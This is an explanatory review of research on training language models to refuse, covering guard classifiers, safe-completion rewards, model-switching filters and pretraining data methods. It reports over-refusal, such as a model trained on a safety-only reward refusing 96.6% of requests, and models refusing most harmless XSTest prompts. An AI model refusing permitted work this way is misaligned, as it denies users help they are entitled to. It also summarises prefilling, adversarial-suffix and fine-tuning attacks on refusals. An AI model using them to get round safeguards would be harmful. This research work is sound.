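| Harmless request, helpful answer | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 60 | 60 | 6 |

Both methods remove the same number of harmful answers. The harmful-text filter leaves 70 refusals, 60 of them needless, so most of the refusals a model learns from are of harmless requests. The three-label rule leaves 97 refusals, only 6 of them needless, but it wrongly removes nine good refusals because the classifier labelled the harmful requests as harmless.

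### A grade between safe and unsafe

All these labels are yes-or-no decisions, which work poorly for borderline material. Nvidia's Aegis dataset has a "needs caution" category, and Nvidia released one classifier that treats those cases as harmful and another that treats them as harmless. Qwen3Guard later combined both options in one classifier. It grades text as safe, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" means that whether the text is harmful may depend on the context or application. Users can choose to count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

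People rarely used the middle grade, "controversial", when labelling, so the Qwen team generated most of these labels automatically. It split its training data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each half, one with a larger proportion of safe examples and the other with a larger proportion of unsafe ones, which made one stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked a sample as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. These labels therefore show that a sample's classification changes with the mix of training data. That is a reasonable but indirect sign of a borderline case, and people wouldn't necessarily disagree about the sample.

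The team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for its largest version on seven English sets of requests, against 85.8% for WildGuard. But that average uses whichever mode did better on each set, and with the mode fixed it falls to about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. The advantage on answers holds in a single mode, at about 84% in strict mode against WildGuard's 79.9%. The 2025 versions appear to be current, since *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark published in August, evaluates them, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard* points to the same models.

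Qwen3Guard labels refusal separately from safety. In a sample output that Qwen published, one line marks the answer "safe" and another marks it as a refusal. An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows why both labels are useful in training. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only when Qwen3Guard judged its output safe. WildGuard then rated 100% of the answers safe, but the model's refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, so if that rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless requests.

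A second version of the reward also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. The model trained with this reward refused 5.3% of the time, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of its answers safe. Since most of the requests were harmful, this suggests that the model had learned to answer safely without refusing. A stricter judge, a large Qwen model, rated 86.5% of the answers safe, so some of them may have included harmful details.

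Other researchers have used a scale instead of categories. In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) wrote 17 rules on subjects such as general safety, medical advice and respect for vegans. Several language models scored each answer under each rule from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the average became the training label. The resulting filter can score each rule separately, so a developer can choose a different cut-off for each. On the team's four human-labelled test sets, the filter agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.624 against 0.630, where 1 is perfect). Neither figure is especially high, so annotators still disagree even with a finer scale.

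### Finding refusals already in a dataset

Many training sets contain unplanned refusals because developers often train one model on another model's answers, including its refusals. Rao and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked models to comply with harmless but sensitive requests. The models refused so often that the team had to add a note saying the request was not harmful.

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) did this with 256 examples from the safety-tuning dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, and found that most answers containing a refusal open with it and then give a reason. Phrase matching works well when refusals follow such a formula, but many don't. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared it with human labels on 50 answers to harmful requests. Phrase matching never labelled a compliant answer as a refusal,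 but it found only 36% of the refusals. A Llama-based guard model, a safety classifier built from a language model, found 84% and correctly recognised 88% of the compliant answers. The sample is small, and because every request was harmful, a classifier that detects harm rather than refusal can score well on it.

Phrase lists can also mislabel ordinary answers as refusals. The list that Rao and colleagues tested includes "I'm sorry, but" and "I cannot assist", but also "my knowledge cutoff" and "September 2021", a date that some older models gave as the end of their training data. The list would therefore label an accurate history of September 2021 as a refusal. On WildGuard's test set, it scored an F1 of 66.3% for refusals, more than 20 points below WildGuard.

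Even a perfect detector would mix different kinds of refusal. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum and colleagues studied refusals in datasets used for instruction training and human feedback. As the title suggests, a model may decline because it lacks the ability or information to help, or because it ought not to. They counted both partial and complete refusals, and noted that refusals in the data strongly affect a model's safety and how often it makes things up. They also noted that outsiders know little about the refusals in most such datasets because companies keep the data private.

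The distinction between "should not" and "cannot" refusals matters when a developer cleans a dataset. Whether a "should not" refusal belongs there depends on the request and the developer's policy, while a "cannot" refusal depends on the model being trained. "I can't look up today's weather" is a correct answer from a model without internet access, but a model with access may learn from it to refuse requests it should answer. Developers therefore have good reason to remove refusals that are wrong for their model. They should still keep some "cannot" refusals, because a model that never sees one may learn to invent an answer instead. To find the wrong refusals, they need the request, the answer and some indication of why the model declined. WildGuard's three labels cover the request and the answer but not the reason for declining.

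### How reliable the labels are

Most guard models give a confidence with each label, and a developer might reasonably send the uncertain cases to human reviewers. That works only if confidence matches accuracy. If a classifier is 95% confident about each of 100 answers but labels only 80 correctly, the gap is 15 percentage points. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

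calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for WildGuard on requests and 11.4% for MD-Judge, another classifier, on answers. Anything above 10% is usually considered poor. The models were mostly overconfident, and several, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On a set of jailbreak requests, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a high F1 score doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is reliable. A developer who reviewed only low-confidence samples would miss many of the mistakes.

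The error also varied with the model that wrote the answer. For the first Llama-Guard, it ranged from 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers from Solar. A developer should therefore check a guard model on answers from the same source as the training data. The researchers reduced the error by adjusting the confidences afterwards. One method, temperature scaling, makes extreme probabilities more moderate, but it doesn't change the safe-or-unsafe labels, so it can't correct wrong ones.

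Some apparent mistakes are differences in policy. Qwen3Guard's two modes show this because they use the same classifier and differ only in how they treat controversial text. On requests from the Aegis dataset, the largest version scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored higher in loose mode (81.3%) than in strict mode (68.8%). Neither mode suits both datasets, and a developer who merged their labels would be training on two contradictory policies.

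The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found more of this inconsistency in labels for requests than in labels for answers. According to the report, this is because some dataset makers let borderline requests through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others want to stop risky requests before the model sees them. In refusal training, a refusal of a borderline request is kept as an example if the request is labelled harmful, but deleted as needless if the request is labelled harmless.

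OpenAI's moderation dataset has another problem as a test of chat labels. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on its guard models, points out that the texts come from Common Crawl and resemble neither users' requests nor models' answers. Google's team treated each text as a model's answer to an empty request, while Rao and colleagues treated each as a request, so the two teams' published scores on this dataset come from different tasks. The mismatch with chat may also help explain WildGuard's calibration error on the dataset, which Liu and colleagues measured at 33.8%, its worst result on their seven sets of requests. The dataset is much better suited to testing classifiers that sort web pages, such as HarmFormer.

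## When is refusing the right answer?

The request alone often doesn't determine whether a model should refuse. A full answer to a reasonable question may be dangerous, and a model may be able to respond safely and usefully to a hostile one. A developer who keeps refusals of harmful requests and deletes refusals of harmless ones assumes that the request is enough to decide.

Refusing on safety grounds is appropriate when any answer detailed enough to help would be too risky to give, considering the request, its context and the likely use. How much risk is acceptable depends on policy, but under this definition the topic alone can't determine whether to refuse. The questions in each row below share a topic or a phrase, yet most policies would treat them differently.

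| Answer | Refuse | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| How do I blow up a photo to poster size? | How do I blow up a parked car? | The meaning of "blow up" |
| How did radio broadcasts encourage killings in the Rwandan genocide? | Write a broadcast like those about an ethnic group in my town. | Whether the answer explains incitement or is incitement |
| Why is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia? | How could I fill a room with that gas before anyone notices? | The likely use and the detail required |

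A word list would probably not separate the two questions about blowing things up, and a topic classifier might not separate the two about genocide. The chemistry pair is harder because even the answer to the harmless question tells a would-be poisoner what to combine. But manufacturers print the same warning on bottles, so refusing would protect almost nobody and could endanger someone cleaning a bathroom. The answer becomes dangerous when it adds quantities, timing and concealment. Benchmark designers use similar pairs to check whether a model responds to meaning or only to wording.

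Wybitul (2025) argues that most requests fall in a grey zone, where the same output may be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it and why. One example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know that, but so would someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. Wybitul proposes checking whether the user has verified access to that subject, because the text of the request isn't enough to decide whether to answer.

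A user's stated purpose can also rule out an otherwise acceptable answer. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should decline to help a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with harm

Models also have good reasons to decline requests that couldn't hurt anyone. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on when models should decline, sort the reasons into three groups: the question has no clear answer, the model doesn't know the answer, or answering would conflict with human values. They express each as a score from 0 to 1, where *x* is the request and *y* is the model's proposed answer:

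- *a*(*x*): how answerable the request is
- *c*(*x*, *y*): how confident the model is in its answer
- *h*(*x*, *y*): how well the request and answer fit human values

The model should decline completely if any score is 0 and answer completely if all are 1. Otherwise, the system's designer chooses how to combine the scores, and the model may give a partial answer. The values score also has a version that depends only on the request, *h*(*x*), so the framework can represent both a model that bases its decision on the request and one that bases it on the response it is about to write.

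In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum and colleagues divide the reasons more finely, into 16 categories. The examples below illustrate some of them.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Should not: developer's instructions | A shop's assistant declines to discuss anything but orders |
| Should not: privacy | A user wants a stranger's home address |
| Cannot: invalid premise | A user asks why the Moon is larger than the Earth |
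| Cannot: missing context | A user asks for a bug fix but doesn't include the code |
| Cannot: unknown information | A user asks who will win an election in ten years |
| Cannot: skills | A user wants a calculation beyond the model's ability |
| Cannot: modalities | A user asks a text-only model for a drawing |

The categories overlap. A text-only model asked for a graphic image has both a "should not" and a "cannot" reason to decline, so von Recum and colleagues allow several labels per refusal. They do not settle which refusals are justified, because that depends partly on culture, law and personal views.

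"I can't help with that" is rarely the best response to a "cannot" problem. The user who asked about the Moon needs a correction, and the one with the bug needs to know that the code is missing. Wen and colleagues count correcting a question as a form of declining. They also count a cautious answer with a disclaimer, though several of the refusal studies described earlier treat that as compliance.

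Most test sets cover only one group of reasons for refusing. Wen and colleagues cite CoCoNot, a 2024 project by Brahman and colleagues, as work that favours testing a wider range. According to the survey, Brahman and colleagues found that teaching models to decline for more reasons by fine-tuning all their parameters made them prone to over-refusal and reduced some of their general ability. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, lessened both problems and still taught the models to decline when they should.

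Researchers disagree about whether declining is one general skill or several. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal pattern of activity that controls declining for each of Wen and colleagues' three groups. It tested only two small models and checked only whether they declined, not whether their answers were correct.

### How OpenAI rewards a safe answer

Older safety training taught models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse in this way, fully answered the request written like an engineering exercise but flatly refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", so a person planning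 harm could have got the details just by using the more technical wording.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, evaluates the model's answer instead. It builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI assigns each safety-related request to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own policy. A reasoning model receives the request, the policy, and an instruction to choose among a full answer, a limited safe answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model discards unsafe results. OpenAI then trains the new model on the request, reasoning, and answer, but not the policy text, so the model has to learn to apply the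 policy without seeing it.

Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores the safety of each answer, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a safe alternative. Suppose someone asks how thieves defeat keyless car locks. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

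| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete working procedure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An overview with too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The older method gave a flat refusal the highest score if the training data labeled the request as harmful. The newer method gives that refusal a very low score, and the model scores best by helping as much as the policy allows.

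OpenAI also changed what counts as harm in its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, models had to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. Now an answer counts as harmful if it would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting usually do this, but a general summary usually doesn't.

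GPT-5 declined to give any of the figures requested in the technical version of the firework request. It pointed the user to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals, and offered a circuit template without numbers. This response is safer than o3's answer and more useful than o3's flat refusal, but someone running a legal display still wouldn't get the figures they asked for. In its reasoning, GPT-5 described the response as a polite refusal.

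### The results, and the trouble with partial answers

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a more realistic but less conclusive test because those models differ in many other ways. An automatic grader scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

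The team then asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

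(The second column doesn't add up to 100% for each pair because reviewers could call a tie.)

The largest gain in the automatic grader's scores was on malicious requests, where safe-completion training raised helpfulness by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a flat refusal scores 1 on that scale, a response with general safety education scores 2, and one with suitable alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points by refusing more constructively, without giving a malicious user anything they asked for.

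The main objection to safe-completions is that a partial answer can still help someone do harm, and it reveals much more than a flat refusal. An overview may give the user the right technical term to search for, or rule out a method that wouldn't work. A patient user could also ask for several overviews and put them together.

Yuan and colleagues respond with evidence on how serious the remaining failures are. They graded unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of the harm they could cause. Among unsafe answers to 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall. In the human review of the controlled pair, safe-completion training reduced clearly unsafe answers by a third.

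Safe-completion models seem to make less dangerous mistakes, which partly answers the objection. But the researchers graded each answer separately, so they didn't measure what someone could assemble from several acceptable ones. The controlled model also became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where we would expect trouble if the objection were right. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity.

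Developers who find the objection persuasive can still make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model to explain its refusals and suggest safe alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

### When the model never gets to answer

An apparent refusal can come from a filter rather than from the model, as the test of Opus 5 showed. In this system-level block, a classifier outside the model prevents it from responding, and the user may see an error, a pause or an answer from a different model.

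Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, relies heavily on such classifiers. At launch, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. Anthropic told users when this happened and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

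Some of the flagged requests were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. The classifier made the mistake, so the downgrade was not a refusal by Fable 5.

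A classifier can react to something the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories. If a check flags something and the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of moving to another model.

These switches make refusals hard to measure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Anyone testing Fable 5 there who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

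Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when requests seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic dropped the plan within days, after strong criticism, and made the downgrade visible. Secretly weakened answers would have counted as compliance in most refusal tests.

### Strict and permissive lines

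Much of the disagreement over where to draw the line comes down to a trade-off. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a request would misuse the answer, that it would let each of them do extra harm *H*, and that it would bring each of the others a benefit *B*. Ignoring everything else, refusal is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one person in 100,000 would misuse the answer, *H* has to be about 100,000 times *B* to justify refusing everyone. A ratio that large is plausible for help with a biological weapon but hard to believe for advice on car theft. Only the extra harm counts, and providing information that anyone can find in a library adds little.

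Anthropic argues for strict refusals in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most people asking them had legitimate reasons. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere, and it considered the possible harm catastrophic. It also argued that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The classifier therefore has a safety margin, meaning that it blocks some requests that are very likely benign.

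The case for permissiveness starts with the benefits lost to those blocks. Anthropic's own examples show how closely useful and dangerous biology can overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic components of snake venom. A rule against discussing pathogens or toxins would obstruct both kinds of work. OpenAI's test of meaningful facilitation is more permissive because it allows general information about a dangerous subject and withholds the operational detail. It is meant to reduce *H* while keeping some of *B*.

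The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Anthropic usually sends a blocked question to a weaker model, so the user still gets some help. It expected to narrow the block, and in August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches between models by about 85% in its own testing. Everyday health questions and many clinical tasks now reach Fable 5, but questions Anthropic considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to another model. Anthropic plans to give professional researchers access through separate programmes, which would let it treat the same question differently depending on who asks.

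### Refusing part of a topic

A developer may also want a model to be stricter within one subject than most models are. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a model meant to refuse to write political manipulation or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. They call where to draw this line "a normative deployment choice", so developers could reasonably draw it differently for a civics tutor and a general assistant. The researchers work for Multiverse Computing and were testing the company's own method.

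The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that refused only 9.5% of the political requests they wanted it to refuse. To make training data, they instructed the model to refuse each request and kept the successful refusals. One attempt per request left almost 20% without a usable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.2%.

Training on the resulting refusals raised the refusal rate on the target requests to 84.8%. It also cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though all the training requests were about politics. But the model also began refusing 74% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2% before training.

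The team made the boundary between answering and refusing more precise by training the model on about 5,000 harmless questions with ordinary answers. These came from a set of pairs, which the team made by turning each harmful request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless question on a neighbouring subject. In a separate run that used one attempt per refusal, the added training reduced refusals of harmless questions near the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also reduced refusals of their harmful counterparts from 91.9% to 87.7%. On the 1,539 test pairs, the model answered about 443 more harmless questions and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

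Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the extra manipulation would be, which is again a policy question. The experiment covers one topic and mostly one small model. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkSafe, the earlier method they built on, reported better results on general safety tests, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. ThinkSafe trained models on a broad range of harmful requests instead of political ones.

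## Does removing harmful text make a model refuse better?

Removing harmful text from pretraining data usually makes a model write less of it, but controlled experiments don't show that it makes the model refuse better. After refusal training, nearly all the models in these experiments declined plain harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Differences appeared when researchers attacked the finished models or trained them further. The models that kept refusing most reliably had learned from text about harm that researchers had rewritten or marked as dangerous. Simply deleting harmful text could leave refusals less durable.

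### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made their models produce less of it, but also made the models worse at recognising it. This matters for refusal because a model can't reliably decline a toxic request that it doesn't recognise as toxic.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether adding toxic text to training data could make the finished model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on mixtures with different proportions of clean and toxic text. As the toxic share grew, the base models wrote more toxic text, but the toxicity became easier to remove afterwards.

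The proposed explanation is that a model represents toxicity more distinctly when it is trained on more toxic text. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of those numbers. In a model trained on little toxic text, this direction overlaps, or is "entangled", with the directions of other concepts.

The overlap matters because of how Li and colleagues removed the toxicity. They used inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's internal activity while it writes. In simplified form, if *h* is the activity, *t* is the toxicity direction and *a* is the strength of the adjustment, the new activity is:

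*h*′ = *h* − *a* × *t*

Subtracting *a* units of the toxicity direction, *t*, also changes any concept whose direction, *u*, overlaps with *t*. If both directions have length 1, that change is −*a* × (*t* · *u*), where *t* · *u* is the overlap. For example, if toxicity and discussion of religion have an overlap of 0.6, reducing toxicity by 10 units reduces the model's representation of religion by 6. If the overlap is 0.1, the reduction is only 1 unit, so a developer can reduce toxicity much more before damaging the representation of religion.

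On two standard tests of toxic output, the models trained on toxic data achieved a better trade-off between lower toxicity and general ability. But the tests measured how toxic the models' text was, not whether the models declined requests. The benefit also depends on the later adjustment, without which adding toxic text would make the model more toxic.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

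Maini and colleagues tested several alternatives to deletion together. Using their 0-to-5 harm score, they kept documents that scored 0 and had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. The rewritten versions keep the facts and explain why the material is sensitive. They come in 12 styles, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and total more than 100 billion tokens. One original document was an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them.

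The researchers turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into the refusal dialogues described earlier. They wanted each refusal to acknowledge the request without judging the user, explain the problem and, where appropriate, offer an alternative. They also varied the dialogues by replacing the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and roles such as "student" and "teacher".

Llama then turned these dialogues into "moral education" data, which resembles articles on an educational website and explains why an action is harmful without a user asking for help with it. The aim was to teach the reasons behind refusals outside the chat format.

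The last technique was a harm tag, a special token that marks text as potentially unsafe. The team inserted it at random positions in harmful documents, amounting to 5% of their length, and never put it in safe ones. A model trained on this data learns to expect the tag near harmful material, which makes it possible to steer the model as it writes. The team's method for this, SafeBeam, works as follows:

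1. The model proposes several ways to continue its answer.
2. For each one, SafeBeam calculates the probability that the harm tag would come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most likely continuations from the other half and repeats the process.

The researchers applied these methods to 1.7-billion-parameter models and compared them with a model trained on the original data. That data was already fairly clean because its web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection chosen for educational value. All the models went through nearly the same post-training, with ordinary conversations and safety examples that included WildGuard's training data. Models that had seen harm tags also received some tagged examples at this stage.

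### Refusals before and after further training

The team tested the models at three points. Base models can't follow instructions, so the researchers rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages and checked how the models completed them. After post-training, they tested the models on four standard sets of harmful requests. They ran the same four tests again after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data with no harmful content, in this case the school maths problems in GSM8K.

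The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| | Base model | After safety tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

A developer who tested only after safety tuning would conclude that the pretraining data hardly mattered. The difference between models was much larger after the maths training, which weakened refusals in every model but weakened them less in those with safety pretraining. Maini and colleagues describe the increase for safety-pretrained models as marginal, but without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

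To find out which data helped, the researchers added the new material in stages and measured attack success after the maths training each time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 documents and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 23.0% |

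Training on only the safest documents made refusals five points worse than training on the unfiltered corpus. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the filter also removed facts and variety, which may have affected the result. Refusals were measured after maths training, so the result shows that the filtered model's refusals were less durable, but doesn't show that they were worse to begin with.

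Most of the text added to the best corpus in this experiment would be "topical" in Mendu and colleagues' terms, because it discusses harm without promoting it. The results are therefore a stronger argument against removing everything on a dangerous subject than against removing toxic pages.

Some of the published figures disagree. The final result in the table is 20.0% in the text but 23.0% in the chart, and Maini and colleagues kept 20.0% in the text of a later revision. The chart is probably right, because it matches the 23.0% in the main comparison. According to the text, moral education produced the largest gain, but the refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 points and moral education by at most 5.1. The text also lists a rate of 11% for the safety-pretrained base model, but the chart shows that rate only with SafeBeam.

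SafeBeam also accounts for much of the headline result. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Maini and colleagues report a reduction from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in the earlier chart), comparing a standard model writing normally with a safety-pretrained model using SafeBeam. The data alone lowered the rate to 23.0%, about half of the improvement.

The harm tags seem to work much better when a model learns them early. After maths training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model trained with tags throughout pretraining, compared with about 30% for a model first trained with them in post-training.

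### When to introduce the rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, tested whether a model should be trained on this material from the start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe documents until they added the rewritten text and refusals. They added these at the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. Never adding them is equivalent to filtering out all the harmful text.

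Before any post-training, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe when writing normally. The safest models had started on the new material after 20% or 60% of training. The same pattern held after safety tuning. After the maths training, starting at about 20% gave the best results. These findings support the earlier result on filtering, but the two studies aren't independent because they share researchers, datasets and most of their design.

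SafeBeam worked best when the model had seen harm tags from the beginning. Sam and colleagues suggest this may be because a model with more practice at predicting the tag gives SafeBeam more reliable probabilities. They also used a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate safe from harmful documents, which was easiest in models that had seen the tags from the start.

Introducing the new material early did not obviously reduce general ability. The model that had it throughout training averaged 37.2% on seven tests, and the model that never had it averaged 36.1%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they scored 12.7% and 6.0%. Rewriting may have preserved facts that filtering removed, although Sam and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of the synthetic text.

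The effect of when a model starts seeing refusals and rewritten text is hard to separate from the effect of how much it sees. A model that starts after 20% of training has 480 billion tokens left, while one that starts after 60% has 240 billion. The researchers point out that more of this training didn't consistently produce a safer model, so the amount can't fully explain the results. They suggest that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can learn about safety.

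### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that even a perfectly clean corpus wouldn't be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. To test this, they invented a world of drugs and effects in which they could control everything a model read. The world contains four kinds of statement:

| | Safe effect | Unsafe effect |
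|---|---|---|
| From drug to effect | Drug A lowers blood pressure. | Drug B causes heart failure. |
| From effect to drug | To lower blood pressure, use drug A. | To cause heart failure, use drug B. |

Only the bottom-right statement counts as harmful. A warning that drug B causes heart failure is useful to patients. But a model that reads such warnings, and also learns from safe examples to name a drug from its effect, can infer the harmful statement.

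The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world and taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused direct requests. The researchers then tried prefilling, an attack that supplies the start of an answer for the model to continue. Separately, they fine-tuned the models on harmless data.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after prefilling | Harmful answers after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on harmless questions |
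|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | about 73% |
| Harmful statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given in the text |
| Everything about unsafe effects removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Models trained without the harmful statements could still answer harmful requests because they inferred the missing information. Removing everything about unsafe effects prevented this, but also removed the warnings that patients need. Rewriting did worse than deletion here, but the researchers used a simple template that describes the effect as dangerous. They didn't add refusal dialogues or moral education, so this isn't a full test of Maini and colleagues' method.

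The safety verdicts in the last row are the researchers' own method, safety reflection. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, have a small version of Qwen3Guard judge each passage, and insert the verdict directly after it. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm. After each unsafe verdict, they also add the token that marks the end of a text before continuing with the next passage, so that the model learns to stop once it has written something harmful. Maini and colleagues' tags sit at random positions, sometimes before the harmful passage, so they don't teach a model to judge what it has just written.

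Li, Tang and colleagues also tried the method on real text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, with verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. They attacked the models by prefilling and by using a program to search for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. The table shows how often a GPT-5.4-mini judge found that the model complied.

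| Where the model saw verdicts | Prefilling | Added string, AdvBench | Added string, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

(AdvBench and DirectHarm4 are sets of harmful requests.)

Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection, and most of the improvement came from post-training. But models trained on verdicts in both stages did best, perhaps because they had learned from a much wider range of text. They identified 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for models trained on verdicts only in post-training, though their precision was slightly lower (94.9% against 97.8%).

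The protection against fine-tuning depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The researchers mixed a few of the original post-training examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. With both measures, attack success was 0% after benign fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out both measures.

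### Did the safer models refuse too much?

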